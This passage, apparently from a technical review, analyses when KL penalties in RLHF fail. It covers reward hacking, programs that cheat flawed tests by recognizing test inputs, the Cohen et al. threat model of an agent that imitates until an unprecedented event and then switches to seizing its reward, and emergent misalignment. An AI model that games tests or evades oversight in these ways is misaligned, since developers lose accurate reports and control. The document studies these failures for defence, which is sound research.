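Under the base model, the proxy correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88). But the rare output C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. As the penalty goes to zero, the optimal model always gives C, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Gans reports only this limit, where the KL is log 50, or 3.9 nats. Calculating the stages in between shows that acceptability first rises to 0.86, at about 0.6 nats, because training shifts probability from B to A. It then falls, returning to its starting value at about 1.1 nats.

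In both examples, training helps while the KL is small, which is consistent with the earlier bound on average scores. Such failures occur mainly at larger divergences, where a developer who monitors the KL has some warning.

Real reward models show the same kind of dependence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six recent reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, the best incorrect response starts to outscore the best correct one at roughly

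n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 samples if the means differ by 1, and about 3,000 if they differ by 2. The best-of-n formula gives a KL of at most 1.1 and 7 nats, respectively. A modest improvement in a reward model's average accuracy can therefore greatly delay the failure without removing it.

Failures can also begin at small KL. Gui and colleagues examined public data from 2024 on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. In three of these, picking the higher-scoring of two responses lowered accuracy, even though best-of-2 sampling has a KL of at most 0.19 nats. With best-of-32 sampling, which has a KL of at most 2.5 nats, the share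 of correct programs in these three fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of the three used a Starling 7B reward model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked normal in the 2024 tests.

Gui and colleagues also tested which statistics predict where a limit on n would help. The spread of the highest scores predicted this worse than chance. The correctness of the highest-scoring responses predicted it very well, as did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking. The shape of the score distribution matters for the theorems, but a developer would learn more by checking whether the top-scoring responses are correct.

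A low average error on test data can't replace that check. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good outcome, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow optimization to produce a bad one. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes divergence from a starting model. This happens because a test on the base model's responses weights each error by how often the base model gives that response. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-billion response by 1,000 points, this adds only 0.000001 to its average error. But at a KL of 0.1 nats, training could make the response common enough to inflate the average reward by 6.8 points.

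### Pass-or-fail rewards

Much training now uses a reward of 1 if an answer passes a check, such as a set of tests for a program, and 0 if it fails. Such a reward cannot have a heavy tail, and its average cannot exceed 1, so the result about unlimited gains does not apply.

A flawed check can still reward programs that cheat, for example by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. These programs score 1, as correct ones do, so the optimal model under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of both kinds by the same factor. Cheating programs therefore make up the same share of passing programs as they did under the base model.

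On easy problems, cheating should stay rare. If the base model solves a problem honestly 30 percent of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, a model trained until it always passes will cheat about three times in a million, at a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the base model.

The same rule has the opposite effect on problems that the base model almost never solves. Suppose it solves such a problem honestly once in a billion attempts and cheats once in a thousand. With β = 0.1, the optimal model passes 96 percent of the time, but only about one in a million of those passes is honest. The KL on that problem is 6.4 nats. If such problems make up 1 percent of the prompts and behavior on the rest does not change, the average KL is only 0.064 nats. Users who once got a program that plainly failed would now get one that appears to work, which may well be worse.

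Training would easily find this exploit, because a cheat that occurs once in a thousand attempts turns up early in any sizable run, long before an honest solution does. Looking for outlier rewards would not expose it, because cheating earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest pass. To detect it, someone would have to read the programs or test them on inputs the model has not seen.

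## When the base model only imitates the behavior that is trusted

A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to its base model, which is reassuring only if the base model behaves acceptably. One reason to trust the base model is that it learned to predict text written by people, and there are things those people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that stays close to such an imitator need not stay close to the people it imitates, even if the imitator reasons ideally and however much human behavior it has learned from.

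They wrote that all leading language models were trained with a penalty toward a purely predictive base model. That description doesn't fit every current model. RLHF usually starts from a version that already follows instructions, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. The argument matters wherever a developer relies on keeping a model close to an imitator for safety.

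### Close in one direction only

Let τ be the people's own distribution over responses. Training a base model to predict their text minimizes the average of −log π0 over what they wrote, which equals KL(τ‖π0) plus a constant. Good training therefore makes KL(τ‖π0) small, and the fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(π‖π0) small. Someone who trusts the people would want a limit on KL(π‖τ), but neither of the other two divergences limits it.

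Cohen and colleagues prove this with the example of a coin flip. The people never produce heads. The base model and the trained model both produce heads with probability ε/2, for some ε no greater than 1. Then KL(π‖π0) is zero, because the two models are identical, and KL(τ‖π0) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the trained model sometimes does what the people never do. Unlike a distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be very near a third without being near each other.

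The failure is narrower than an infinite divergence suggests. Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, so applying Pinsker's inequality twice gives

TV(π, τ) ≤ √(KL(π‖π0)/2) + √(KL(τ‖π0)/2).

If both divergences are 0.02 nats, no event can be more than 20 percentage points more common in the trained model's responses than in the people's. But small divergences no longer protect against rare events. Suppose people do something once in a trillion responses, the base model does it once in a thousand, and the trained model does it once in a hundred. If nothing else differs, KL(τ‖π0) is 0.001 nats and KL(π‖π0) is 0.014 nats. Both are small, yet the trained model does this ten billion times as often as the people do.

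### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that in situations without precedent, a careful imitator has to overestimate the probability of a behavior this badly. Their argument matters because a skeptic could object that a good enough imitator would not make such a large error.

The imitator is Bayesian. It keeps a list of weighted hypotheses about how people behave and predicts by taking the weighted average of their predictions. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

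Suppose the imitator has watched clerks answer a million letters politely, and the power has never failed. One hypothesis is that clerks always answer politely. Another is that they answer politely until the power fails and then send blank pages. Both fit every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights has not changed, and more letters answered with the power on would not change it. When the power first fails, the imitator must give blank pages a probability at least as large as the second hypothesis's share of the total weight.

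The size of the share depends on the initial weights. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that output probabilities. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). If the clause about the power failure adds 20 bits to a program, the longer version starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Simple behaviors are therefore the hardest for such an imitator to rule out. Maximizing a reward can be simple in this sense, because a short program can describe a search for high-reward actions even if running it would take an enormous amount of computation.

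An imitator that only samples from its predictions would seldom do any of this. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would likely not cause human extinction. The risk arises when training optimizes a reward on top of the imitator, because this can make a one-in-a-million behavior certain at a KL divergence of about 14 nats.

### Theorem 1

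Let E be an event that happens now for the first time. Let U be the proxy reward for the agent's whole history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let v be any value below the highest expected reward still achievable, as the Bayesian predictor estimates it. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Theorem 1 states that some policy π has an expected reward above v and a divergence from the imitator of at most

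KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ · log 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d.

Here p is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that joins the parts. (The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound. The proof supports the version above.)

The proof pairs every program on the imitator's list with a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and follows it. The twin needs a description of E to detect when to start, a description of U to score the candidates, and the number v·p to determine when to stop searching. These additions lengthen the program by at most Δ bits, so each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio still holds at that point.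 Since all the weights sum to 1, the twins together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ).

From that moment every twin follows the same policy π, so the imitator gives each sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 2^Δ, whatever the agent does or observes. Its logarithm is at most Δ·log 2, and so is the average of the logarithm. Because the bound holds for every sequence and not just on average, a cap on the likelihood ratio would exclude this policy only if the cap were below 2^Δ.

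The length of the agent's remaining life does not appear in the bound. If Δ were 100 bits, the KL for everything the agent did afterwards would be at most 69 nats, or an average of 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. The agent also doesn't need to act differently before E. KL adds up over time, and copying the imitator adds none, so the agent can copy it until a suitable event occurs and then switch.

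More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events without precedent. Proposition 2 in the paper states that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T arrives", which are always new, and relies on some huge numbers having very short descriptions. The next such number might lie far beyond any agent's lifetime, so the proposition is less alarming than it sounds. But even if the event has to come soon, describing an ordinary step number T takes only a little more than log₂ T bits, so a million times as much data adds little more than 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the bound.

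The argument from this theorem to danger relies on two premises. The first is that near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. Their example is an agent that thwarts human control and permanently sets its own reward to the maximum. The second is that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

The size of Δ is also unsettled. Cohen and colleagues call d small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but even compact code for these could take hundreds of bits or more. At 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, and a developer who capped the KL at 10 nats could not conclude from the theorem that a reward-maximizing policy stays under the cap. The theorem does show that a developer can't safely let the cap grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime or the quantity of training data. The switch adds to the KL once for an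 agent that works through one very long task, but it does so in every conversation for a chatbot that starts each one afresh.

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary of systems that come closer to it. This is only a reason for caution, because a trained network might give an odd but simple behavior much more or much less probability than Solomonoff induction would, especially on unfamiliar prompts.

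The paper also proves that capping total variation instead of KL would be worse. Under such a cap, the highest-reward policy raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, however unlikely they were under the base model. This holds even if the base model imitates the people perfectly. With a cap of 0.01, the policy could do something that people never do as often as one time in a hundred, whereas any finite KL from a perfect imitation would rule it out.

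### A teacher that says nothing

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which was trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the policy being trained wrote the teacher's lines. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base model for measuring KL. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive its sentiment was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

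The usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence did not work. Once the policy found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from starting to learn. The researchers instead built a KL budget into the policy. Before each token, the network outputs the share of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the network's probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that produces that much KL divergence. The researchers slowly raised the total budget during training to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

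With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the policy used nearly all of them to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

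Most of the KL came from the first few lines, because the base model continues the pattern already in the transcript. Suppose it leaves the teacher's first line blank 1 percent of the time. If all the earlier lines were blank, it leaves the second blank 20 percent of the time, the third 70 percent, and each later line 98 percent. Constant silence then adds 4.6 nats on the first line, 1.6 on the second, 0.4 on the third and 0.02 on each one after that. Twenty silent lines add up to 6.9 nats, and forty add up to only 7.3.

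This makes the average KL per token misleading. When the researchers doubled the episodes to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budgets the same, the average per token halved. The share of blank lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average about 0.04 nats per token, but the model stayed silent much more reliably with the first. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

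They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The less optimized teacher usually won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points, too small to put the direction of these results in doubt. It is less clear what the results imply about small divergences, because the KL budgets are small only when divided by the number of tokens. Even at 10 nats, the event bound rules out almost nothing, and by the best-of-n formula, 20 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1.3 billion samples.

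It is also hard to separate the effect of imitation from that of a poor reward and a large KL budget. Showing that imitation was at fault would require knowing how often real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence. A KL of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training has such a teacher. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from the people than from Mixtral. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate, and collections of text may well contain damaged transcripts with missing lines, which Mixtral would be correct to assign some probability to.

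Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports only part of their theory. Reinforcement learning steered a predictive model into a simple behavior that people would rarely show. But the experiment does not show that high-reward behavior tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

Measurements on other models also find large changes concentrated in few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training comes largely from the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal begins. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 83 percent of token positions showed almost no divergence from the base model after training with a method that had no KL penalty,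 and more than 98 percent did with another method. The remaining positions are not necessarily at the start of the response, so this is evidence that the change is concentrated, but not that it happens in a single switch. Some training changes more of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training after which the per-token KL stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but very low on general ones.

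### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but replacing the base model with a pessimistic Bayesian imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any serious hypothesis gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and counts one as serious if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action.

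Suppose three serious hypotheses about what the person would do give "send the email" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, with "wait" as the only alternative. The pessimistic imitator never sends the email, because a single serious hypothesis that gives it probability 0 is enough to rule it out. The imitator waits with probability 0.5 and asks for help with probability 0.5.

The proof that this repairs the gap is short. Write ν for the pessimistic imitator and suppose that the true description of the people, τ, is among the serious hypotheses. Then ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action a, so log[π(a)/ν(a)] is at least log[π(a)/τ(a)]. Averaging over the trained model's actions gives

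KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Any cap on a policy's divergence from the imitator therefore also caps its divergence from the people. If the people never do something, ν gives it probability zero, and so must every policy with a finite KL from ν. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's initial weight, that hypothesis stays on the serious list forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The price is a dependence on human help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer over time, because the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is at most

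|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis. The bound is finite but can be astronomically large. In their toy example, the imitator learns to pick restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from 531,441 hypotheses with α at 10⁻¹⁴. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is no limit at all on a run of 32,768 steps.

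The imitator did far better than that, asking for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of the steps that called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The example shows that the method can work with a tolerable number of requests when the truth is on a short list of hypotheses. If the demonstrators were people, no list would contain the exact truth. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name this as a main weakness, along with the difficulty of choosing α. A small α makes the true hypothesis less likely to be dropped, but it also keeps more false ones on the list, which leads to more disagreement and more requests.

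This constraint may also rule out every useful action, so Cohen and colleagues let the policy decline to act. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. The counterargument was that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would not have taken the steps toward it themselves.

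That last point is hard to dismiss, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits superhuman performance. But the limit is looser than the objection implies. A policy that takes only actions a person might take can still choose among them much better than any person does, much as an excellent chess player chooses better among the same legal moves. The method excludes strategies that contain a step no person would consider, and some of those would be valuable.

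Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for language models. An obvious substitute is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method of this kind with a guarantee. Given k models, the method draws a response from one of them at random and computes its probability under each model. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful response is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and the user doesn't need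 to know which models those are. For example, suppose three of five models each give a harmful response one time in a million. With s = 3 and R = 20, the combined rate is at most 20 in a million, even if the other two models are malicious. With s = 1, the average of the s lowest values is just the lowest probability, which the pessimistic imitator also uses.

This guarantee requires models that agree, though it does not require a true hypothesis. With R = 20 rounds, the method fails to answer 12 percent of the time if each round has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, and 98 percent of the time if the chance is 0.1 percent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The models must also not share a flaw. Cohen's argument gives a reason to worry that they will, because imitators that learned from similar text might all allow the same simple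 behaviors.

Related work uses parts of this idea. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate portions of a set of human preferences and combine them by a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. They aim to prevent over-optimization of preferences, and their theoretical guarantee covers a simplified setting in which a table can list every case. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with a mentor can learn to earn high reward even where some mistakes are permanent, while the fraction of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. The agent must be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations.

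Bengio and Michael Cohen have since pursued a design that does not use reward for consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a Bayesian predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, so that training never favors a prediction for the effects it would have. The system records most human text as evidence of what someone claimed, which should keep the predictor from adopting the writers' goals. A guardrail uses the predictor's estimates of harm to withhold risky answers. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones. It gives requirements for the step that converts ordinary text into such records, but no completed algorithm.

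## Prompts and situations outside the average

Even when the base model is trustworthy, behavior can change completely on some prompts while the average KL stays small. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a KL of 10 nats and the others have none. The average is only 0.001 nats, but on the affected prompts, 10 nats is enough for the new model to always give a response that the base model gave once in 22,026 attempts.

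An earlier calculation showed that concentrating a change on a few prompts hardly affects how common a rare output can become overall, but it does affect who sees the output. If the output can follow any prompt, nobody can predict when it will appear, and a person who gets it can usually ask again and get a normal answer. If it follows one kind of question, everyone who asks that question gets it every time, and anyone who discovers the question can produce the output at will.

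The average still limits how many prompts can change this much. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with a KL of k or more is at most the average divided by k, so an average of 0.001 nats allows a KL of 10 nats on at most one prompt in 10,000. In that limiting case, a test on 500 prompts would probably miss all such prompts, and the measured average would be zero. If the test included one, the measured average would be 0.02 nats, twenty times the true average.

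This limit applies only when prompts are as common in use as in the set the developer averaged over. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in that set, the average KL in use is at most c times the average over the set. If one kind of prompt makes up 0.01% of the set but 10% of real use, c is at least 1,000, so an average of 0.001 nats over the set would allow an average of 1 nat in use. If some prompts in use are absent from the set, c is infinite and there is no limit.

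### The worst model within an average budget

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, work out how bad a model can become within a fixed average KL. In their setting, a developer trains a model for safety, and someone else later uses it as the base model and fine-tunes it for another purpose, such as mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the average KL instead of the KL on each prompt because fine-tuning for a task has to be free to change behavior a lot on prompts about that task.

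The worst model for a given budget ρ is a mirror image of the optimal model in RLHF. It gives each response a probability proportional to π0·exp(−r/λ), where r is the safety reward and λ is a single number, the same for every prompt, that makes the average KL equal ρ. For small budgets, the mean reward falls by about

√(2ρ · Var),

where Var is the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. To the same approximation, the KL on each prompt is proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. The worst model therefore changes most where the base model's responses differ most in quality, and hardly changes where every likely response is equally good.

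The formula is exact if the scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution. Suppose they do, with standard deviation σ, on some share of the prompts, and every response to any other prompt gets the same score. The average KL is 0.001 nats throughout.

| Share of prompts on which scores vary | KL on each of those prompts (nats) | Fall in mean score on those prompts | Fall in mean score over all prompts |
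|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.045σ | 0.045σ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.45σ | 0.0045σ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4.5σ | 0.00045σ |

Shrinking the vulnerable group makes the overall mean safer but the vulnerable prompts less safe. In the last row, the typical response to an affected prompt is as bad as the worst of about 250,000 responses from the base model, yet the overall mean barely changes. This is acceptable to a developer who cares about average quality, but not to one who cares about requests for help with weapons, which might well be one prompt in 10,000.

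Sabbaghi and colleagues use the analysis to design a training method for the first model. It puts extra weight on low-scoring responses, which reduces the variance of the reward and therefore how much a later change can lower the reward. They trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them to write code. Models trained with this method kept 22 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than models trained the ordinary way.

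Their theory covers only later models within the KL budget they chose, which is large. Most of their fine-tuning runs on grade-school mathematics stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which would add up to 150 nats over a 500-token response. The theory also averages KL over the prompts from the first stage of training, so someone who fine-tunes the model on mathematics cannot tell how much of the budget they have used by measuring KL on mathematics problems.

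### Weight changes that the training prompts barely register

A network can change a lot on some prompts while hardly changing on thousands of others, even though the same weights produce its responses to all of them. The mathematics of small weight changes shows how this can happen.

Write u for the change in the weights. The average KL is zero when u is zero and can never be negative, so it has no term proportional to u, and for small changes it is approximately

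½ · uᵀFu.

Let F be the Fisher information matrix and u a small change in the model's weights. Then uᵀFu is the average squared first-order change in the log-probability of a response. The average is over the training prompts and the base model's responses to them. A weight change that leaves those log-probabilities unchanged adds almost nothing to the KL, however much it changes the model's responses to other prompts.

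Suppose a simplified model chooses between two answers by adding up weighted features of the prompt, and the sum gives the log-odds of the first answer. One feature measures how much a prompt concerns wild food. It equals 1 for the mushroom question but only 0.01 for the training prompts, which are about the news. If training raises that feature's weight by 5, the log-odds rise by 0.05 on the training prompts, where the KL is at most about 0.0003 nats, and by 5 on the mushroom question. If "Yes, eat it" had a probability of 1 percent before training, it now has 60 percent, and the KL on that question is 2.1 nats.

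A KL penalty would permit this change, but something in training would still have to cause it. A weight that hardly affects the responses to the training prompts also has little effect on their average reward, so plain gradient ascent would move the wild-food weight only a hundredth as fast as a weight whose feature equals 1. But common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, so a small but consistent gradient can produce as large a step as a big one. Random noise can also push the weights in directions that affect neither the reward nor the penalty.

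Latif and colleagues analyze noise in evolution strategies, a training method that adds random perturbations to the weights and moves toward those that scored well. If each update contains independent noise, the variance of the accumulated drift grows in proportion to the number of updates. Their method adds an anchor that pulls every weight back toward its starting value, and under the same assumptions the variance levels off. The anchor is equivalent to replacing F with the identity matrix, so it resists movement equally in all directions, including those that barely change the model's outputs on the training prompts. The drawback is that it resists harmless changes in the weights as strongly as harmful changes of the same size.

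The same researchers describe a practical case in which KL and behavior were measured on different prompts. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests. During training they placed a safety instruction before every request, because if the model never refuses, the training algorithm has no refusals to reinforce. They tested the model without the instruction, since people who download an open model may not use one. One run used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a KL penalty toward the starting model.

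That penalty measured KL only with the safety instruction present. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL limits the change in the unsafe rate under that instruction, but bounding the change in ordinary chat would require measuring KL there. Latif and colleagues conclude that the small values in their training logs do not bound the change users would see.

The researchers based their conclusion on analysis, and they did not find a large hidden shift in their experiment. They gave the models 200 harmful requests without the safety instruction and sampled eight responses to each. The starting model gave unsafe responses 15.4 percent of the time and the GRPO-trained model 15.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −1.9 to +1.6 points. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93 to 88 percent, which may be a side effect of the training, though this result comes from a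 single run. The anchored method, which had no KL penalty, lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9 percent. Training with the instruction can therefore change behavior when the instruction is absent, and in this case the researchers intended the change.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a harder test for a penalty that covers only the training prompts. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated questions. One model suggested self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. The small Llama model that began giving harmful advice about a marriage after training on bad medical advice is a milder example.

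Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four domains at a time. The penalty compared the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on those training texts, so it did not cover general questions or responses that the fine-tuned model wrote itself. The researchers asked the models 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also tested the models on held-out questions from the training domain.

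The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | The same, with penalty | Misaligned in the trained domain, no penalty | The same, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

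The penalty cut misalignment on general questions, which it did not cover, by 90 to 92 percent in every domain, and the larger model showed a similar pattern. The misalignment rate was still above the 0.08 percent measured before fine-tuning. The penalty also removed 31 to 62 percent of the behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

The Fisher account suggests why a penalty on medical prompts might protect answers about lifestyle. If the same change in the network produces both the bad medical advice and the general misbehavior, it alters the model's outputs on medical prompts, so the penalty discourages it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a shared change. When a model was fine-tuned on a narrow task, its internal activations shifted in substantially similar ways on training prompts and general test questions. The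 shifts were more alike where the activations for the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. Activations from before fine-tuning could also predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would become, so a developer might be able to identify some at-risk prompts in advance.

If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment is a favorable case for the penalty. The penalty would do much less to prevent a change that affected only prompts with little in common with the training data.

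Two other methods in the same study help separate the effect of which texts a constraint covers from the effect of what it constrains. One penalized changes in the network's internal activations on the same training texts. It had almost no effect, and misalignment on general questions stayed between 20 and 27 percent in the three advice domains. Covering the training texts is therefore not enough, although a stronger penalty might have worked better. The other method added ordinary requests with good answers to the training data, one for every 20 harmful examples. The researchers chose requests with good answers to which a misaligned model assigns especially low probability, and left out refusals. This cut general misalignment by 94 percent on average but left misalignment in the trained domain about as high as before.

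This comparison favors including general prompts in the training over penalizing change on the narrow ones. The KL penalty prevented much of the broad change by holding back the narrow change too. Examples of good behavior on other prompts held back only the broad change. (These examples are not a KL penalty, so the comparison does not show how a KL penalty on general prompts would perform.)

The penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which was clearest when Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra with the meanings of the arithmetic symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, depending on the version of the task, but the model trained with the penalty never got above 1 percent. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, where the model scored 45 percent with it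 and 42 percent without.

Kaczér and colleagues also describe findings by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that make the protection look less secure. Training with a KL penalty had kept misalignment narrow, but a small amount of further training without the penalty made it spread. Soligo and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by saying that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain. If they are right, an anchor on the weights might favor the broad change over the narrow one.

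The exact rates are uncertain because each comes from a single training run and depends on the judge. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored part of the data with GPT-4o, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the scores could change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs, and says that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalizes so broadly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Its misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this depended largely on differences in response length.

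A tenfold reduction in all four domains is unlikely to be an artifact of this kind. It is good evidence that a KL penalty on narrow data can limit some changes elsewhere, but a developer can't use it to determine how small the KL on that data must be before general behavior is safe.

### Situations the model creates

An agent that acts over many steps partly determines what situations it will face next, whereas a chatbot's first prompt comes from the user. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a road beside a cliff. A slightly higher chance of turning sharply toward the edge hardly changes the car's distribution over actions but greatly changes where the car ends up.

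Suppose that at each step the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of driving off the cliff and the trained model has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The KL is 0.006 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the chance of having driven off the cliff is 0.1 percent for the base model and 63 percent for the trained model.

The total KL for the whole drive is a better warning. The road and the car respond to a given action the same way under both models, so they add nothing to the divergence. By the chain rule, the total is the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences, about 3.7 nats. The event bound applies to this total, so keeping the total to 0.02 nats would limit the rise in the probability of a crash to 10 percentage points. But over 10,000 steps, that is an average of only 0.000002 nats per step.

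Laidlaw and colleagues study an average KL per step that gives earlier steps more weight. They prove that in some environments, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can have an arbitrarily small KL from a safe policy and still lose nearly all the reward it could lose, while every optimal policy has an arbitrarily large KL from the safe one. In those environments, a KL limit tight enough to prevent the loss also rules out every optimal policy.

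A two-state environment in their paper illustrates the first half. The agent earns nothing until it takes a certain action, and then earns 1 per step forever. Suppose the safe policy takes that action with probability 5 percent at each step. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the safe policy earns 83 percent of the maximum. A policy that never takes the action earns nothing, yet its KL divergence from the safe policy is only 0.05 nats per step.

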